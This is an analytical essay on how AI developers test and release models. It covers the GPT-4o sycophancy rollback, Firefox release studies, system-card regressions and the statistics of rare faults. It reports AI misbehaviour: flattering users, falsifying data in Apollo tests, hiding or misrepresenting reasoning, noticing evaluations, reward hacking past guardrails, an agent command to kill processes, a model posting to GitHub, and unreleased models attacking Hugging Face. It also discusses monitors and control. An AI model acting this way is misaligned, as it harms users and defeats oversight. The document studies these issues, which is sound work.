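A change to a model's system prompt can take effect within hours. OpenAI made one to GPT-4o's the same night its staff concluded that the April update was misbehaving, and it says the change removed much of the harm. Such a change counteracts the model's training without altering it, so the underlying tendency remains.

A rollback removes all the new training and takes a day or more. OpenAI had to restore the earlier GPT-4o gradually to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Retraining takes longest, usually weeks, and the developer then has to check the result. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

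OpenAI has added a quicker remedy for agents, which are models that act in other software. Its new monitor can pause a session while the model is working and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Of these remedies, only the monitor can act before the damage is complete.

Supporters of rollback tend to pass over its limits. It works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. GPT-4o's safeguards weakened in long conversations, and a rollback can't fix such a weakness if every earlier version shares it. A rollback also discards the new version's improvements along with the fault. Nor can it retrieve information that has already left the developer's control. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's post on GitHub, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen the training method it contained. Six successive record-setting entries cited the post, one of them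 from a competitor's model. The spread of the method hurt nobody, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to retrieve a customer's private data had the model posted that instead.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

Mozilla's *Rapidity* (2011), written a week after the first release on the new six-week schedule, claimed that "Small, frequent releases improve quality, too." Khomh and colleagues tested the claim on every version of Firefox released in 2010 and 2011, roughly a year on each side of the switch. They compared the versions using the crash reports that the browser automatically sends to Mozilla and the bugs that engineers had linked to those crashes.

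| Measure | Major versions about a year apart | Major versions six weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported after release, per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Crashes per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days |
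| Share of those bugs fixed | At least half, in almost every version | Less than half, in every version |

These results partly support both sides. Mozilla's engineers fixed bugs much faster, as supporters of rapid release would expect, but they fixed a smaller share of them. One engineer explained that easy bugs and bugs needing weeks of work used to be handled in the same long cycle, but the hard ones now moved to later releases. The earlier crashes seem to count against the new schedule, though they may be partly due to the many other changes Mozilla made to the browser at about the same time.

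The study covers one browser and counts only bugs linked to crashes. It also compares few versions, so it could have missed a modest difference in the number of bugs. Only two of the six Mozilla employees the researchers contacted replied.

Mozilla also tested each version for about 18 weeks before releasing it to the public. Each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels, and Mozilla could release a new one every six weeks because several were moving through the channels at once. Each channel was meant to reach about ten times as many people as the one before, and one of the engineers said that rapid release would have been impossible without these volunteers. Firefox therefore offers evidence that a developer can release often without much harm if each version still gets months of testing, but not that a few days of testing are enough.

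Even with 18 weeks, testing became narrower. Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues studied 312,502 runs of Firefox's 1,547 mostly manual tests in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*. In a summary of an earlier version of that work, Khomh and colleagues report that the number of volunteers running these tests fell from more than a thousand to about thirty after the switch. Those who remained ran tests more often, but ran a smaller variety and covered fewer operating systems. People who blame short schedules fear something similar will happen with AI models.

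Later research offers only limited support for the benefits. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) reviews work on Firefox which found, contrary to expectations, that finished fixes did not reach users any sooner under the rapid schedule. The paper itself studies urgent patches, which engineers move ahead of the normal queue, and warns that these could cause new failures. Khomh and colleagues mention that Escrow.com cut its defects by 70% after moving to two-week cycles, but the company reorganised its teams and adopted several other practices at the same time, so nobody can say how much the shorter cycles contributed.

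A much wider study found no significant difference between projects with different release patterns in how long fixes took, what share of bugs developers fixed, or how long bugs survived from one release to the next. In *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?*, Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues (2021) examined 420 open-source projects with almost 64,000 releases between them. They sorted the releases into five groups by the time until the next one, from a few days to more than a year. Nearly all these projects already released quickly, with a median of ten days between versions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of moving from slow releases to fast ones. The researchers measured how developers dealt with known bugs, not how many bugs each release contained or how much harm those bugs did.

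### Where a model differs from a browser

The software studies give some support to frequent release, but a trained model lacks several features that made rapid release workable for Mozilla. Engineers write a browser in separate parts, so if a change to the bookmarks menu causes a crash, they can usually find and remove the responsible lines and keep the rest of the release. Post-training adjusts numbers that the model uses for every kind of answer, so engineers could not have removed the "Nerdy" style's goblins from a finished model by deleting a line of code.

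Changes to a model also combine differently from changes to a browser. One Firefox engineer guessed that most of the browser's bugs came from merging work that teams had developed separately. But Mozilla could run the same automated tests on each branch before and after merging, and a crash or a wrongly drawn page is plainly a failure. With GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and the other merged changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

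The most serious difference between browsers and chatbots is in the feedback developers get. When a browser crashes, it sends a report and the user is annoyed, but a chatbot that flatters its user may get a thumbs-up. If the developer then trains on those ratings, real use will strengthen the fault it was supposed to expose. Supporters of iterative deployment are right that contact with users produces information, but a developer has to know which faults users don't complain about.

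### Harm before the correction

When a developer learns about a model's faults from public use, the people who use the model before it is repaired bear the harm. Supporters reply that testing would have missed many of these faults anyway, and that a staged rollout keeps the number of people affected small. A staged rollout does this only if the developer widens access slowly enough to notice problems. OpenAI finished rolling out the April 2025 update in two days, before it had recognised the problem. Some harms also build up too slowly for any short rollout to reveal. The conversations described in the families' lawsuits went on for months.

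The developer must also learn from one release before the next. OpenAI learned the lesson of the goblins after it had begun training GPT-5.5. When a developer releases models faster than its engineers can explain their faults, it learns little between releases, which defeats the purpose of the policy.

Most users also did not agree to take part in a test. Firefox's volunteers knowingly chose to install unfinished versions. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It later promised to announce such updates with their known limitations, and planned in some cases to offer an optional "alpha" phase for people willing to try a model before launch. Those measures would answer much of the objection if the company applied them consistently. Mozilla went further and gave organisations that disliked constant change a version that changed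 less often, which it maintained through nine regular releases. An AI developer could similarly let cautious customers stay on a version whose faults are known.

The policy fails almost completely when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone to run the model and train it further. The developer cannot recall copies from other people's computers. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepts that before publishing weights, a company should consider how a malicious person might modify the model. Supporters can treat published weights as an exception that calls for longer testing, and OpenAI took roughly this approach in its outside review of gpt-oss. The exception fits somewhat poorly with the policy's history, because the policy grew out of second thoughts about withholding GPT-2's weights.

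Agents raise a similar problem, since restoring an older model does not restore a deleted file or unsend an email. Developers can reduce the danger by limiting an agent's permissions, asking the user before sensitive steps and pausing suspicious sessions. OpenAI's experience suggests that these measures help but leave gaps. One action that its new safeguards missed was a command to shut down every process on the machine that the model had permission to stop. OpenAI classed this case as low-severity, but the command would have done damage if it had not timed out.

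The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger that AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction, raises a more fundamental objection. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, a developer should wait until it knows how to avoid it, rather than proceed and work things out along the way. OpenAI answers that it learns from weaker systems in order to be prepared for a dangerous one. The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from one model carry over to the next. OpenAI concedes part of MIRI's point when it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Learning from mistakes is much easier to defend for problems with lower stakes, such as flattery or careless file handling.

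### Whether to release the strongest models at all

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that by late 2026 many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

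The sources gave two main reasons for their doubts. More capable models are better at reward hacking, and may bypass safety guardrails if that earns a higher score. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. If that is right, a careful internal trial may reveal less than it used to. The report establishes that the doubts are serious, but its sources are anonymous and it doesn't give the share of employees who hold this view.

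Neither company dismissed the concern. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, the spokesperson cited delays in the first stage of a recent model's training, which had allowed more time for security.

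Anthropic's point is strong because unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It is a reason not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that its developer cannot control. Iterative deployment depends on each failure being small enough to survive and correct, which the employees quoted by Mills doubt. Withholding the strongest models also has a drawback. If a company improves its models privately for a year and then releases one, the public will face the kind of large jump that OpenAI adopted iterative deployment to avoid.

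## The view that the launch decision matters more than the time spent testing

Longer testing and faster correction help only if a developer acts on what it learns. Some critics therefore blame the launch decision most. They argue that a faulty model reaches the public because of what staff measure, which results count as a reason to stop a release, and who has the authority to stop it. If a company measures whether users like a model but not whether it flatters them, another month of testing will mostly produce more good scores. If a tester's doubts can't outweigh those scores, managers will release the model anyway.

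Proponents of this view mainly cite the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI has largely accepted that the decision to launch was the problem. Its review of the incident called the launch "the wrong call" and did not mention a shortage of time. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, read the review the same way on his blog. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers.

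OpenAI was reviewing its own conduct, and a misjudgement may be easier to admit than a rushed schedule, so a second account is useful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed the episode for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

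### How OpenAI made the update

Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently, to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They gave the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. A version that staff called HH performed best.

OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes merged into HH, including the reward based on users' ratings, had each looked good alone but together weakened the main reward signal. It has not published the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how this could produce flattery. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and users' ratings for 30%, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. If the main signal counts for only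 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Training pushes the model towards the answer with the higher total, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH afterwards blamed one cause, the excessive weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's published diagnosis adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. The two diagnoses are compatible, and neither has much to do with how long testing lasted. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check for sycophancy.

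### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The results of OpenAI's tests on stored prompts looked generally good, including those for behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like HH. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against its Model Spec and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

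Researchers had known about the danger for years. One warned in 2021 about "sycophant models" that seek human approval above everything else, and Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI could have built a sycophancy test three years earlier, so it is hard to blame the lack of one on a few hurried weeks in April.

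The only warning about HH came from expert testers who talked to it at length. According to OpenAI, some said the model "felt" slightly off and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If these accounts are right, managers had a description of the fault before the release, and OpenAI's review understates how clear the warning was. Testers may have discussed sycophancy among themselves without recording it as a formal finding, but that would still count against the launch process, since the people deciding should have heard about it.

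OpenAI then had to decide whether what it called "subjective flags" justified holding back an update with good scores. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Neither account names the person who decided. The Model Behavior team could evidently object to a release but not prevent it.

### From Thursday's launch to Tuesday's rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement on the update.

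Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was heavily praising them and calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as OpenAI acknowledged.

Staff monitored these reactions over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed its standing instructions. On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT met in a makeshift war room in San Francisco, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took until about Tuesday.

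That version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI told the public that GG had "more balanced" behaviour, which was true compared with HH. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

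The choice of GG supports the launch-decision view better than anything that happened before the release. By Monday OpenAI knew, without further testing, that its recent models flattered people, and it accepted some flattery in exchange for better performance elsewhere. Perhaps that was reasonable for most users, who wanted help with their homework or their code. However, GG had also been the default during some of the worst conversations that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. Executives had also been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

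### Daily return as a measure of quality

In its review, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it examines in an A/B test, but says it launched the model because users liked it. The newspaper's account is more specific, citing four employees who said that users who had HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. By then, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

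Turley had introduced such measures in early 2023, when OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the product. He recalled that this was controversial because colleagues were used to judging their work by whether it impressed people as research. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the practice, saying that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

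That is a fair argument for a tool that people use to translate letters or find bugs. It's weaker for a companion, because people may also return to something that flatters them or that they depend on. OpenAI had some evidence of this. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a product team that treats every increase in use as a success will count some of these people as satisfied.

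OpenAI trained HH partly on what users liked, then judged it partly by daily return and thumbs-up ratings, which also reflect what users like. A model that had learned to please users would do well in both training and the A/B test, so the A/B result was not independent evidence that the training had worked. Only the expert testers applied a different standard, and OpenAI gave their opinion less weight.

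OpenAI kept its usage goals after the incident. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that its newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A usage target gives managers a reason to prefer the evidence that favours a launch, though it does not prove that they would release a worse model to meet it.

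### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI made its promises in the two statements it published that week. Besides treating misbehaviour as a reason to block a launch, announcing even subtle updates and letting volunteers try some models early, it undertook to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before every launch
- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
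- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- collect and use feedback in a way that favours users' long-term satisfaction

The promise to block launches over behaviour was the most important because it changed what could count as a reason to stop a launch. A sycophancy test would have caught HH, but there may be no test for the next fault, and the decision would then depend on whether a tester's unease is enough to stop the launch.

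### What later system cards show

OpenAI did build the sycophancy test, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. The result on real conversations is more convincing because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model trained this way may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring system detects.

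Sycophancy then mostly disappeared from the published results. The cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant have no section on it, though OpenAI may well still test for it privately. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's community forum, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI thereby kept its promise to announce subtle changes, but outsiders can't use a one-sentence summary of internal tests to compare one model with the next.

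OpenAI now publishes scores for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania, which are closer to the serious harms. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), these tests did not exist when it released the August version of GPT-5's default model. When OpenAI later ran them on that version, only 50.7% of the model's answers passed on emotional reliance and 27.3% on mental health. The October update scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the model behaved in ordinary conversations. Still, three months after the sycophancy affair, OpenAI had released another model without a test for a danger that its own researchers were already studying.

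OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says that by November the safety review before each release included tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Staff could therefore see a regression before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, also report regressions, and OpenAI released all four models.

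| Model for everyday chat | Stored or simulated conversations, compared with the previous version | Trials with real users before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance | Mental health slightly better, emotional reliance worse, both uncertain |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Worse on self-harm and sexual content | No increase in bad answers about self-harm |
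| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Significantly worse on gore and sexual content | No increase in bad answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Significantly worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations | No increase in bad answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance |

OpenAI's testing is in some ways clearly better than it was in April 2025. Its trials now count bad answers as well as user satisfaction, and it publishes conflicting results. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 84.2% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, then fell to 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 91.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, so the models have not become steadily worse. OpenAI also added a separate filter to stop graphic sexual material from reaching users.

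But results from trials with real users still seem to take precedence over conflicting evidence, and such trials are poor at detecting rare faults. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it warned that these trials are small and give very imprecise results for rare answers. If a model gives one bad answer in 10,000, a trial with 50,000 answers will contain about five bad ones, and nobody could reliably distinguish that model from one that produces seven. A finding of "no increase" may therefore mean only that the trial was too small to detect one. OpenAI promised to investigate the disparities between its two kinds of results in all three of the 2026 cards in the table, and was still repeating the promise in identical words in August, five months after first making it.

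The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 shows the same latitude. OpenAI replayed old conversations and predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% of answers to 0.07%. It judged that the model still met its "safety bar", but in discussing the forecast it did not say what rate would have been too high. It also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for in coding tasks, though still rarely. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI promised to investigate if replayed conversations showed a "more substantial deterioration", but did not define one. A company that sets no limit in advance can see the result first and then decide that it is acceptable.

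The clearest case of behaviour blocking a model's progress came in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI restricted the model at first, then made it widely available to staff as a coding agent. These controls followed the attack on Hugging Face and concern agents that might break out of their limits. They show that OpenAI can make behaviour a condition of going ahead, but not that a chatbot's personality has ever stopped a launch.

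System cards can't show whether testers' objections have stopped any releases since 2025, because OpenAI publishes the cards only for models it releases. They also don't show whether hands-on testers now have more influence.

### The reply from those who blame the schedule

People who blame short schedules can point out that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, work on sycophancy evaluations had started before HH came out, and OpenAI concluded that it should speed that work up. If the company had waited for the evaluations, it would probably have caught the fault. On this argument, the distinction between a bad launch rule and a short schedule is partly artificial, because a developer that releases models continually will keep launching them just before the relevant test is ready. The tests for emotional reliance also arrived after GPT-5 had launched.

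Delaying a release protects users only if the model already in use is safer than the new one. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and an improved version on 3 October. If it had held GPT-5 back for those eight weeks, people would have stayed on GPT-4o, which Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found was worse at recognising mental health problems.

A near deadline also makes a warning easier to override. Turning "it feels off" into something managers can weigh takes time, because staff have to collect a few hundred answers, agree on what counts as flattery, grade the answers and compare them with the old model's. They could do this with two spare weeks, but if the launch is two days away, managers have to weigh a definite delay against a vague worry. OpenAI's history offers some support for this, since Murati had delayed earlier launches for the safety teams but refused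 to do so in May 2024, when the date was fixed. For April 2025 the argument lacks its main premise, because neither OpenAI nor the newspaper's sources mention a deadline for HH.

The schedule's critics have a better argument in OpenAI's first statement, where the company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If users enjoy flattery for a day but tire of it within two weeks, a longer A/B test might have turned against HH. But many users complained as soon as the update was public, which suggests that the A/B test measured the wrong thing.

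A short testing period can also limit the evidence available for a launch decision, however good the company's rules for making that decision are. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour in most tests, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Given these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

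### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The most useful evidence about HH would be the dates when the Model Behavior team first objected, when managers chose the release day, and when the sycophancy test was due to be ready. The launch decision was at fault if the team objected weeks before a date that could easily have moved, but the schedule deserves much more of the blame if the team objected the day before a fixed launch. OpenAI must have these dates, but its review starts the timeline on the day of the rollout and doesn't give the length of the A/B test.

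If OpenAI has kept a copy of HH, it could also use HH to replay conversations from early April 2025 and score the answers with the sycophancy test it built later. OpenAI has done something similar for GPT-5.1 and found that replayed conversations would have exposed that model's "calculator hacking" before release. If the test identified HH's flattery within a day, the original testing window was long enough for a team with the right test. If the flattery emerged only over many days of use, the team would also have needed more time. The replay method generates one answer at a time, so OpenAI would need longer simulated conversations to check the second possibility.

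The best evidence about launches in general would be a record of every objection testers raised, how close the release date was, what managers decided and whether the fault later appeared in public. If managers overrode warnings just as often when they had months to spare, longer schedules would do little by themselves. The record should include warnings that came to nothing, because expert testers must sometimes dislike a model that turns out to be fine. Without knowing how often that happens, outsiders can't say how much weight OpenAI should have given its expert testers in April 2025.

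## What additional testing time can and cannot find

An extra two weeks of testing helps a lot in finding some faults and very little in finding others. The difference depends on how rare the fault is and whether testers can recognise it when it appears. The amount of testing needed to find a rare fault can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its conversations, and testers hold n conversations with it, each independent of the others. A single conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a completely clean result would be surprising. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a 5% chance, so the largest value of p that remains plausible after a clean test satisfies

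(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If n independent trials show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If testers hold 10,000 conversations without seeing a fault, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, up to 360,000 people could encounter the fault every week. The number may be far lower, or zero, but the testers couldn't tell from this test. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, they would need about three million conversations without a fault, and a fault at that rate would still affect 1,200 people a week.

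With enough computing power, testers can collect a large sample in a few days, because a program can run thousands of conversations at once. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, yet it ran one scenario, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, 30,000 times. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 ordinary runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 runs out of 100. A hundred runs were enough to expose the fault in Sol, but a hundred runs of Astra would have had an 84% chance of containing no falsified data. As models improve, testers need larger samples to find the remaining faults.

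In the other 20,000 runs, Apollo's prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the failure rate under those prompts was no more than 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate in the ordinary runs. Because a few sentences of explanation made that much difference, a test with no failures limits the estimated failure rate only for the kind of prompt that testers used.

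### Why test prompts are not a random sample of use

The rule of three would apply to public use only if testers drew their conversations at random from those the public will have. Developers instead collect difficult cases, because a random sample would contain many requests for recipes and homework help and very few conversations with people in crisis.

Scores on difficult cases can mislead in either direction. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5's default model. On the company's hard test conversations about mental health, the October update cut unsatisfactory answers by about 90%. In real conversations on the same subject, OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65%, which is still large but smaller than the test alone would have suggested.

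Hard cases also tend to be based on known faults. If a team writes 50 scenarios and generates 200 versions of each, it has 10,000 conversations but far fewer independent chances of finding something new. Replayed conversations are closer to a random sample of use, but they record what people said to an older model, and people may bring different problems to a new one.

### Rare faults in a small A/B test

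An A/B test avoids the problem of artificial prompts, and even a small one reaches many vulnerable people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this was 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users at the time. At that rate, if OpenAI gave a new model to a million people for a week, about 700 of them would show such signs.

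To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of psychosis, mania and milder delusions, asked outside clinicians to check its definitions, and used a system that flags matching conversations in real traffic. The company called this an initial analysis and warned that the number could change substantially. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose that, among a million users, the system catches 90% of the 700 people with these signs and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The 0.07% figure also describes the users' condition and doesn't measure how many of them received a bad answer.

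In an invented example, the old model answers 10% of these people badly and the new one 15%. In an A/B test with a million users in each group, staff would find about 70 cases under the old model and 105 under the new one, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. With 50,000 users in each group, they would find three or four cases under the old model and about five under the new one, too few to tell the models apart.

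Staff will see the difference only if they count these cases. If all 700 people stopped using ChatGPT, the proportion of users who returned would fall by 0.07 percentage points, about the difference that chance typically produces between two groups of a million. Some of the 700 might return more often because they liked being told that their delusions were true. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update missed the model's flattery because the test didn't measure it.

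### One success and consistent success

Average scores can hide how often a model fails at something it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

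The researchers measured consistency as the chance that four answers picked from the six would all be right. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83% but a consistency score of only 33%, because ten of the 15 ways to pick four answers include the wrong one. They then multiplied the consistency scores for the four variants to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right.

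| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

On the stricter measure, GPT-6 Astra fails more than twice as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two models seem almost equally reliable if a developer looks only at single tries.

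On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeating questions helps find only the occasional failures, because a single attempt reveals a consistent failure if the question is in the test. Among the 12 best models, when a family of four differently worded variants contained any failure, usually only one variant failed, so a tester who tried a single version would often have missed it.

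The exam measures competence at elementary tasks, and misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, so its percentages don't directly measure flattery or unauthorised actions. Those faults, too, are more likely to occur at least once the more chances a model has to make them, and agents have the most chances because they take many steps in a row. If an agent stays within its authorised scope in 99.9% of its steps, and its lapses are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step task without a lapse.

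### What it takes to find each kind of fault

Sorting faults by the kind of search that exposes them shows where extra days would help.

| Fault | What exposes it | What the search mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| A rare slip in a familiar situation | More samples | Computing power |
| Behaviour that gets worse as a conversation grows | Longer conversations | Computing power for simulated users, months for real ones |
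| An odd tone or habit that no test scores | More skilled testers | Staff, with days or weeks to follow up |
| A known danger that nobody measures | A new test | Staff and months of work, much of it possible in advance |
| A problem that arises from new ways of using a model | Public use | Time after release |

Developers can now test long conversations much more quickly by simulating the users. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used simulated users who reacted to what the model wrote, so that each conversation could develop differently, and it checked every model message instead of only the last. But a simulated user doesn't lose sleep or withdraw from friends over months, so to find harms like these, a developer has to follow real people for as long as the harms take to develop. OpenAI describes recognising risks that become clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs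 may be subtle and scattered through otherwise ordinary messages.

Adding skilled testers is harder than adding computers. More than 170 clinicians worked on OpenAI's mental health improvements over several months, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. But the experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so one clinician's approval of an answer is weak evidence that it is safe. Hiring more reviewers reduces the time needed to read the answers, but reviewers still need time to discuss disagreements and investigate strange answers.

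A new test takes the longest to prepare, but most of the work can come before the testing window. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on X and Reddit after earlier launches. They wrote 321 questions, mostly in May and June 2026, and added variants until 26 July. They then discarded more than half of the resulting families because the original question was too hard for people or because a check found ambiguities and other defects. Sixteen of the 18 models in their results came out after they had finished collecting questions, so testing those models required none of this preparation.

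This supports OpenAI's defence of short testing windows, except where a known danger still has no test, as with sycophancy in April 2025. It also partly supports iterative deployment, since members of the public found the original failures, although the researchers needed months to turn them into a reliable test.

### Faster testing by replaying old tasks

The fastest recent methods mostly collect more samples. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier part of each task fixed and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the next turn. Another model imitated the software tools the agent would have used, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's files. An automated monitor graded each turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably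 not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

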